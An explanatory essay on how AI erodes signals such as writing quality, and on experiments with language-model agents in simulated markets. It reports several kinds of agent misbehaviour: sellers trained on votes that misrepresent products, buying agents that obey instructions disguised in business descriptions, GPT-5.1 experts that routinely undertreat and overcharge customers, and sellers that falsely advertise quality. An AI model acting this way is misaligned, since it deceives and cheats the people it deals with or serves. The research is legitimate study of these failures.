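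Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that algorithmic help with writing résumés increased hires. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this contradicts the signalling account. The results may differ because a résumé mainly lists facts, and clearer writing makes them easier to find. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers before ChatGPT paid more for applicants who tailored their applications, but not detectably more for general qualities such as good English. Help with writing may therefore improve hiring when employers need to understand an applicant, but worsen it when they rank applicants by the effort put into an application.

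### Polished writing in research papers

Journal editors and reviewers also use the quality of the writing as a rough guide to the quality of the research, since careful researchers tend to explain themselves well. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To detect AI help, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those a language model used when rewriting older abstracts.

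After authors first showed signs of using a language model, they posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN than similar authors who showed none. These figures may overstate the effect of the tools, because the method dates adoption from an author's first flagged paper, and an author entering a productive spell has more papers to flag.

To study quality, Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's writing by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

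Spence's argument predicts that a signal will become worthless when it takes no effort to produce, but not that it will come to indicate lower quality. This reversal probably happened because authors who left the most work to the model produced the most ornate papers, much as the quickest AI-written proposals on Freelancer.com scored highest. An editor who doesn't know which papers had AI help sees a mixture of the two groups, so complexity may look uninformative. Publication is itself a proxy for quality, and papers posted in 2024 had only months to get published. The data also end before the release of models that can do much more of the research.

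### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv relies on volunteers to screen submissions, and the labour of writing used to limit how many they received. It took eight years for monthly submissions to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and only two more for them to reach 40,363. In the announcement of a new limit, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there had been a practical ceiling on how fast anyone could write papers, and that AI has put it in doubt. From October 1, 2026, each person may submit two papers a month. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap.

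Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They were up 4 percent from September, while monthly growth over the previous two years averaged just under 3 percent. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) immediately pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

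The rejection rate and the time good papers wait for approval may be better tests of a limit than total submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a relatively small group of authors was sending many poor papers and using up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault 2026). A limit could curb those authors without reducing total submissions, if thousands of others each submitted one more paper.

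The limit does more than ration submissions, because a rejected paper still uses up one of the month's two places. A prolific author who submits a weak paper now loses the chance to post a better one that month. This penalty falls most heavily on people whose papers moderators often reject, as a useful signal requires. It doesn't affect authors who write fewer than two papers a month, however bad those papers are.

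The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on volunteers' time, when a researcher with AI tools and automated experiments may have more than two good results a month. This problem will grow as the tools improve. Other archives have chosen cruder limits. To relieve its moderators, the social science archive SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 (Cohen (2026)). Such a ban is easy to apply, but it excludes good papers along with bad ones.

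### AI music and invented listeners

Music streaming services divide a pool of royalties according to play counts, using plays as a proxy for people listening. Fraudsters exploit this by uploading AI-generated songs and having software play them. This is tampering, because it falsifies the count itself. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a few plays on each of many thousands of songs are harder to notice, and AI makes it easy to produce that many songs.

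The best figures on AI-generated music come from Deezer, a French streaming service with software that detects it. In November 2025, Deezer received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all uploads (Deezer 2025). By October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of uploads on peak days (Wendel 2026). These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If both figures held for the same period, non-fraudulent streams of AI music might have made up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

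Deezer has kept tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations since 2025, labelled them since June of that year, and excluded fraudulent streams from royalty payments. Uploads kept growing anyway, probably because uploading costs almost nothing and the same song can earn money on other services. In July 2026 the company announced that it would also delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*).

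The measures may have done more to limit listening, but the low share of streams doesn't prove it, since few people might have played the songs anyway. Refusing to pay for fake plays directly protects other musicians, if Deezer recognises the plays as fake. Deezer's figures leave out any AI music its software misses. Deezer also sells the software to other companies, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large and detectable.

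Listeners are a poor check on AI music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of people could not tell AI songs from a human one. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74 percent of streaming users believe they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data suggest that 57 percent of people have some. Some listeners may be happy with these songs, but 80 percent want labels, which would at least let them decide.

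### People held back by language

The old signals were also unfair. A capable programmer who writes English slowly may have lost jobs to a less capable one who writes it well, and writing with AI removes that handicap. There is good evidence that AI helps with output. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting language models, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 percent more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24 to 46 percent more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

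In the letter example, suppose that five of the 25 able applicants write English so slowly that a letter costs them $120 too. They don't send one, so employers group them with the 75 less able applicants and pay everyone in that group the average, about $106. The tool ends this discrimination by making all the applicants look alike to employers, who then pay everyone $125. The five are better off, even after spending a dollar on the letter, but employers still don't know that their work is worth $200.

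The slow writers will get fair credit only if someone judges the work itself. That is more realistic for papers than for letters, because a reviewer can examine a paper's method once the language is clear. If reviewers are too busy to do so, Kusumegi and colleagues expect them to rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt many of the people the AI tools had helped.

### Replacing the lost signal

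Employers can ask a language model to read the applications, but this may introduce a new proxy. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds that evaluators prefer some models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality, so an applicant could do better by switching writing tools.

Identity checks can stop one person from applying under many names, which is necessary to enforce a limit per person, but they don't measure ability. arXiv took a related step in January 2026, when it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author because an academic email address was no longer enough. Submissions still reached a record in September, although the rule may have deterred some people from submitting.

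An application fee is the same for everyone, so it sorts people by ability only if able applicants expect more in return. Suppose a job is worth $100 to each applicant, and a good interview gives an able applicant a one in ten chance of getting it and a less able one a one in fifty chance. Applying is then worth $10 to the first and $2 to the second, so a $5 fee discourages only the second. If the employer chooses almost at random, their chances are nearly equal and the fee does little to sort them by ability. A fee can therefore support a real test but not replace one. It may also exclude able people who are short of money.

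Live tests come closest to restoring the old difference in effort between strong and weak applicants, as long as applicants can't secretly use AI. Supervised retests helped to expose cheating in Chicago's schools, but a supervised test measures what someone can do without AI, which is a poor guide to how they would do in a job where everyone uses it. Tests also take time. Jobs in the Freelancer.com sample attracted an average of 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, and the winning bid averaged $108. Testing every applicant for half an hour would take more than 31 hours. Some employers could test five applicants, but they would have to choose those five without a test.

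Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial hires, so that employers can judge people by their work. This suits a company that expects to hire the same programmer again, because it can spread the cost of a few bad trials over many later jobs. Someone who needs only one website can't spread the cost this way.

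## AI agents as buyers and sellers

Someone who needs only one website could let an AI agent choose a programmer. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as buying or selling, for a person or firm. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, reports that Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Sellers can use agents too, so a seller's agent may write an advert, a buyer's agent may read it, and the two may agree on a price before any person looks at the deal.

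Markets where AI agents buy and sell for people could rely less on proxies. A person in a hurry picks a restaurant by its star rating, while an agent could ask 50 restaurants whether they have parking. But agents can also introduce new proxies. A company may train its selling agent on sales alone, and a buying agent may accept the cheapest offer or the first one it receives. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities in simulated markets where language models act as buyers, sellers or both.

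### Training a seller on its customers' choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each model wrote two versions of a text, the characters voted, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

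The audience's vote was the proxy, so training rewarded accuracy only when it won votes. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for harmful content. Each row of the table gives the figures for whichever form of training produced the larger change.

| Model and setting | Content | Before | After | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
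| Qwen, sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% | +0.52 |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +0.32 |
| Qwen, elections | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12% | +3.32 |
| Qwen, social media | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +3.13 |
| Llama, social media | Figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −2.25 |

A large relative rise can be a small absolute one if the behaviour was rare at first. Qwen's 57 percent rise in misrepresentation means about 15 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. Its 12 percent rise in populist language adds about 34 texts, slightly more than the 189 percent rise in unsupported figures. The checks were also broad. One flagged post gave a death toll of 80 where the article had "at least 78", and a populist phrase such as "take back" is not necessarily false.

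Dishonesty also explains little of the models' success. The training that made Qwen's pitches less honest raised its share of votes against the untrained model by less than 0.1 percentage points. Llama's share rose by about 6 points, and the result was nearly the same with human judges, who preferred the trained model's product description in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. But training added only about three misleading pitches per thousand to Llama's output. Even if each of those had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of milder exaggeration, Llama had mostly learned to write more appealing text. The human test measured only persuasion, not whether the descriptions misled anyone.

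El and Zou's results are less consistent than their conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment" suggests. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income, harmful content fell in 7 of 20 combinations of model, training method and type of content, compared with 2 of 20 for the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language rose in every case with both audiences, so those findings are the most secure. The training was brief, and El and Zou did not vary its strength. Stronger optimisation might do more harm, as it did when OpenAI researchers over-optimised a reward model.

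Competition between similar products may add to the temptation to make false claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that merchants who sell the same product have almost the same facts to advertise. Apart from cutting the price, the obvious way to stand out is to invent a feature.

### Buying agents that accept the first offer

A careful buying agent could limit such tricks by comparing offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents do this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a market built at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 invented customers looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors, and agents for up to 300 businesses sent them offers. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's gain was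 that value minus the price paid.

Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and a dish that costs $11 on average. A restaurant that offers both for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. Choosing by price alone would lead the customer to a restaurant that charges $9 but has no outdoor tables, which leaves them $9 worse off.

Every model tested strongly preferred the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. The models often chose the second or third offer in fewer than 7 percent of cases. If real shopping agents behave this way, speed would become an unintended proxy for quality, and a business could gain more from answering faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

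Taking the first offer harms customers more when the offers differ more. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results mattered. If the offers in their timing test were also identical, taking the first was harmless and saved time. Another of their tests gives better evidence of harm. When the market returned 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted unsuitable businesses more often, then accepted a poor offer because it came early.

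In a further test, some businesses tried to manipulate the buying agents with descriptions that claimed false awards, boasted of 50,000 satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at rivals or contained text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and they often sent all their payments to businesses that used disguised instructions. People also use awards and customer numbers as proxies, and an agent that trusts them without checking has no advantage over a person. Newer models may do better, but Sonnet 4.5 still accepted the first offer, so fixing one weakness does not necessarily fix the other.

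### The payoffs of a dishonest repair

Comparing offers is harder when the customer can't judge the service even afterwards. A driver whose car runs again may never learn whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play four expert sellers and four customers in this kind of market.

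Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. A minor one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, who receives 1.6 by staying away. Suppose an expert charges 7 for the major treatment and 3 for the minor one.

| Problem | What the expert does | Expert earns | Customer gains | Total |
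|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | Gives and charges for the major treatment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Big | Gives the minor treatment, charges for the major | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| Small | Gives and charges for the minor treatment | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Small | Gives the minor treatment, charges for the major | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Either fraud earns the expert an extra 4. Overcharging for a small problem only moves money from the customer to the expert. When the problem is big, the customer pays for a treatment that doesn't work, and the customer and the expert are together 6 worse off than under honest treatment.

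Erlei and Meub tested three safeguards. Liability forces the expert to solve the problem, which rules out the costlier fraud. Verifiable treatment lets the customer see which treatment the expert gave, so the expert can't charge for the other. Reputation lets customers recognise experts they have used before, but they can't learn from other customers' experience.

When customers can verify which treatment they received, prices should determine whether the expert has a reason to give the wrong one. If the major treatment is priced at 7 and the minor one at 3, the expert earns 1 on either and has no such reason. If the price of the major treatment falls to 6, the expert earns nothing on it and still earns 1 on the minor one, so a selfish expert would always give the minor one. A customer who compares these margins can predict how the expert will behave.

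### Rules and instructions for AI experts

Liability was the most dependable rule when experts and customers met only once. Under this rule, every customer took part, whatever the experts' instructions, and liability had also solved the problem in experiments with people. However, experts who weren't told to consider the customer still overcharged when they could. With no rules, customers avoided all experts except those told to maximise the two sides' total payoff, who charged so little that they lost money.

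In longer games of 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most customers came back, but the fraud continued. The table shows how often experts gave a minor treatment for a big problem. The figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment with nearly the same set-up, by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter.

| Rules | People | GPT-5.1, no stated aim | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
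|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Verifiable treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Together, reputation and verifiable treatment halved this fraud among people but barely changed it among AI experts without a fairness instruction. This was partly because the AI customers chose by price and ignored what they could infer from the margins. The cheapest expert therefore often got about three of the four customers and lost little business by cheating. When self-interested experts had reputations, customers paid about 4.1 on average. A customer who always gets the minor treatment has an even chance of a solution worth 10, so the expected gain at that price is 5 − 4.1 = 0.9. Customers would have received 1.6 by staying away, yet they took part 78 percent of the time.

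The instruction to care about fairness nearly eliminated undertreatment, but it also led experts to give major treatments more often to people with small problems. This safeguard depends on the expert's owner, who writes the instructions, and a repair company that profits from fraud has little reason to ask for fairness. GPT-5.1 also cheated when its prompt stated no aim. However, that prompt told it to find a strategy for a game between "Player A" and "Player B", and the model might treat a customer with a broken car differently.

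Erlei and Meub also compare total income under the different rules, but some of the apparent effects of the rules could be due to chance. If half of all problems are big and every big one gets the minor treatment, a market can achieve at most about 32 percent of the possible gain over customers staying away. They report 47 percent for experts with no stated aim and no rules, probably because those customers happened to have more small problems than usual.

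### Guarantees that cost a seller money

Liability requires an authority that can make the seller deliver. A staked guarantee is a voluntary alternative, in which the seller puts down a deposit and loses it to the buyer if the claim proves false. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested it with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, over ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers could see only the advertised quality, the price, the seller's ratings and any guarantee. The seller's profit on each item was

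profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the actual quality − any lost deposit.

In this example, the product sells for $8. A high-quality version costs the seller $4 to supply and is worth $12 to the buyer, so an honest sale gains each of them $4. A low-quality version costs $2 and is worth $4, so a seller who passes it off as high-quality without a guarantee makes $6, and the buyer loses $4. If the false listing carries a guarantee with an $8 deposit and the buyer pays $1 to challenge it, the deposit goes to the buyer. The seller then makes 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2, and the buyer gains 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3. If buyers challenge a share p of false guarantees, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the honest $4 when p is above one quarter.

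With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run (13 percent) were false. When guarantees were also available, the average was 14.0 out of 462 (3 percent). Buyers' total gain almost doubled, from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625.

The payoffs alone do not explain this improvement. Buyers had so much money that every product sold, whatever its seller's ratings. Bad ratings cost a seller nothing, so the experiment was not a fair test of reputation. Guarantees were also optional, so a seller interested only in profit could have skipped them, cheated every time and kept the $6. Lei and colleagues acknowledge both points. GPT-4o cheated far less than that even with ratings alone, so something besides profit influenced it. The main themes in its recorded reasoning changed from repairing a damaged reputation to choosing quality and marketing truthfully.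 Perhaps rules about guarantees made honesty seem like the expected way to play.

The results also come from one model and only five runs per condition, and false sales varied widely between runs. In further tests, sellers received messages about financial pressure. When the messages were about higher platform fees or debt, guarantees kept false sales at or near zero. When the messages were about a price war, guarantees made no clear difference (8.0 false sales with them, 9.8 without).

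### Guarantees with human buyers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested staked claims with 250 people as buyers and AI agents as sellers, over about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They report that staked claims limited the sellers' deception.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) describes an experiment of the same size in which the sellers were bots following fixed strategies. Guaranteed products sold better than others, but buyers ended up worse off than in a market with ratings alone. A guarantee raised the price from 10 to 12, and buyers had no extra money, so they bought 11.4 percent fewer products. Some also wasted money challenging true claims.

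The guarantee worked like insurance. Without it, the buyer gained 4 from an honest product and lost 4 from a falsely described one. With it, the buyer gained 2 either way, ignoring the small fee for a challenge, because the deposit made up for a false claim. A buyer who cares only about the average result should choose the guaranteed product only if more than a quarter of the unguaranteed claims are false. The paper also reports fewer false claims in the market with guarantees, but it gives no statistical test, and bots with fixed strategies can't show how a real seller would respond.

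A guarantee also needs someone to judge whether the claim is true. In the experiment with scripted sellers, the judge always knew the truth, but a real platform would need a jury or an inspector, who might be wrong. The guarantee could then become another misleading proxy. According to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, people may at first find a false claim more credible because it carries a guarantee. The danger is greatest for credence goods, where a cheated buyer may never suspect anything and so never challenge the claim. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* examines an alternative for such cases, a reputation penalty that doesn't require the platform to know which claims are true.

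### The case that agents reduce the need for proxies

People use proxies because finding out the truth is expensive, and agents may make it cheaper. In Lei and colleagues' market with ratings alone, 13 percent of sales were false, and each cost the buyer $4. A buyer who could inspect products first and decline false listings would save an average of about 51 cents per purchase. Trusting the ratings is therefore better if an inspection costs a dollar, but a buyer whose agent can inspect for ten cents no longer needs to rely on them.

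In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. Agents could also make it cheaper to find out what people want, verify identities and enforce agreements, which would make previously impractical kinds of markets possible. Staked guarantees on small purchases might be one, since few people would bother to dispute a $10 order themselves.

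A buying agent that can ask questions can choose better than by price alone. The best experimental support for this comes from *Magentic Marketplace*, although its buyers were hasty. The leading commercial models searched for businesses themselves and asked about amenities that the menus left out. They did better for customers than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items. When the market supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

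However, the main test had no dishonest businesses. Agents can easily question sellers, but the answers don't help them identify dishonest sellers if lying is as easy as telling the truth. An agent can check a builder's licence if there is a public register, but it can't confirm from a description that a sofa will last, so it will still need ratings, guarantees or the seller's past record. Agents seem likely to reduce reliance on proxies where independent records exist, and to increase it where sellers can produce persuasive claims faster than anyone can check them.

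Easier communication can cause other problems too. Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion, such as a small business receiving thousands of automated enquiries, and they expect sellers to find new ways to obscure their prices. They consider the overall effect on people's welfare an open question.

Even an agent that serves its user well could harm other people. If 100 agents each book tables at three restaurants and cancel two at the last minute, restaurants may turn customers away and then have empty tables. Each user's gain would then be a poor proxy for the group's gain.

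### From simulations to real shoppers

None of these market experiments measured what shopping agents do with the public's money, though Project Deal, a test inside Anthropic, came closer. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* describes how two models of different strength negotiated in a marketplace among the company's employees. Results differed between the models, and people whose agents got them worse deals did not notice. Employees of an AI company are not typical shoppers, but if other users are equally unaware, satisfaction surveys will be a poor check on shopping agents.

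The simulations also leave out some of the incentives in a real market. The buying agents in *Magentic Marketplace* made mistakes but had no reason to favour a particular business. A company that provides a shopping agent has such a reason if it also sells products or advertising. Stanford HAI notes that it is a design choice whether an agent asks for approval at each step or completes a purchase alone. An agent that asks less often gives the user fewer chances to notice a bias.

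A platform could measure the problem by recording every offer available at each purchase and comparing the agent's choice with the best one. Outside researchers would need access to those records and a definition of "best" written by neither the platform nor the sellers.
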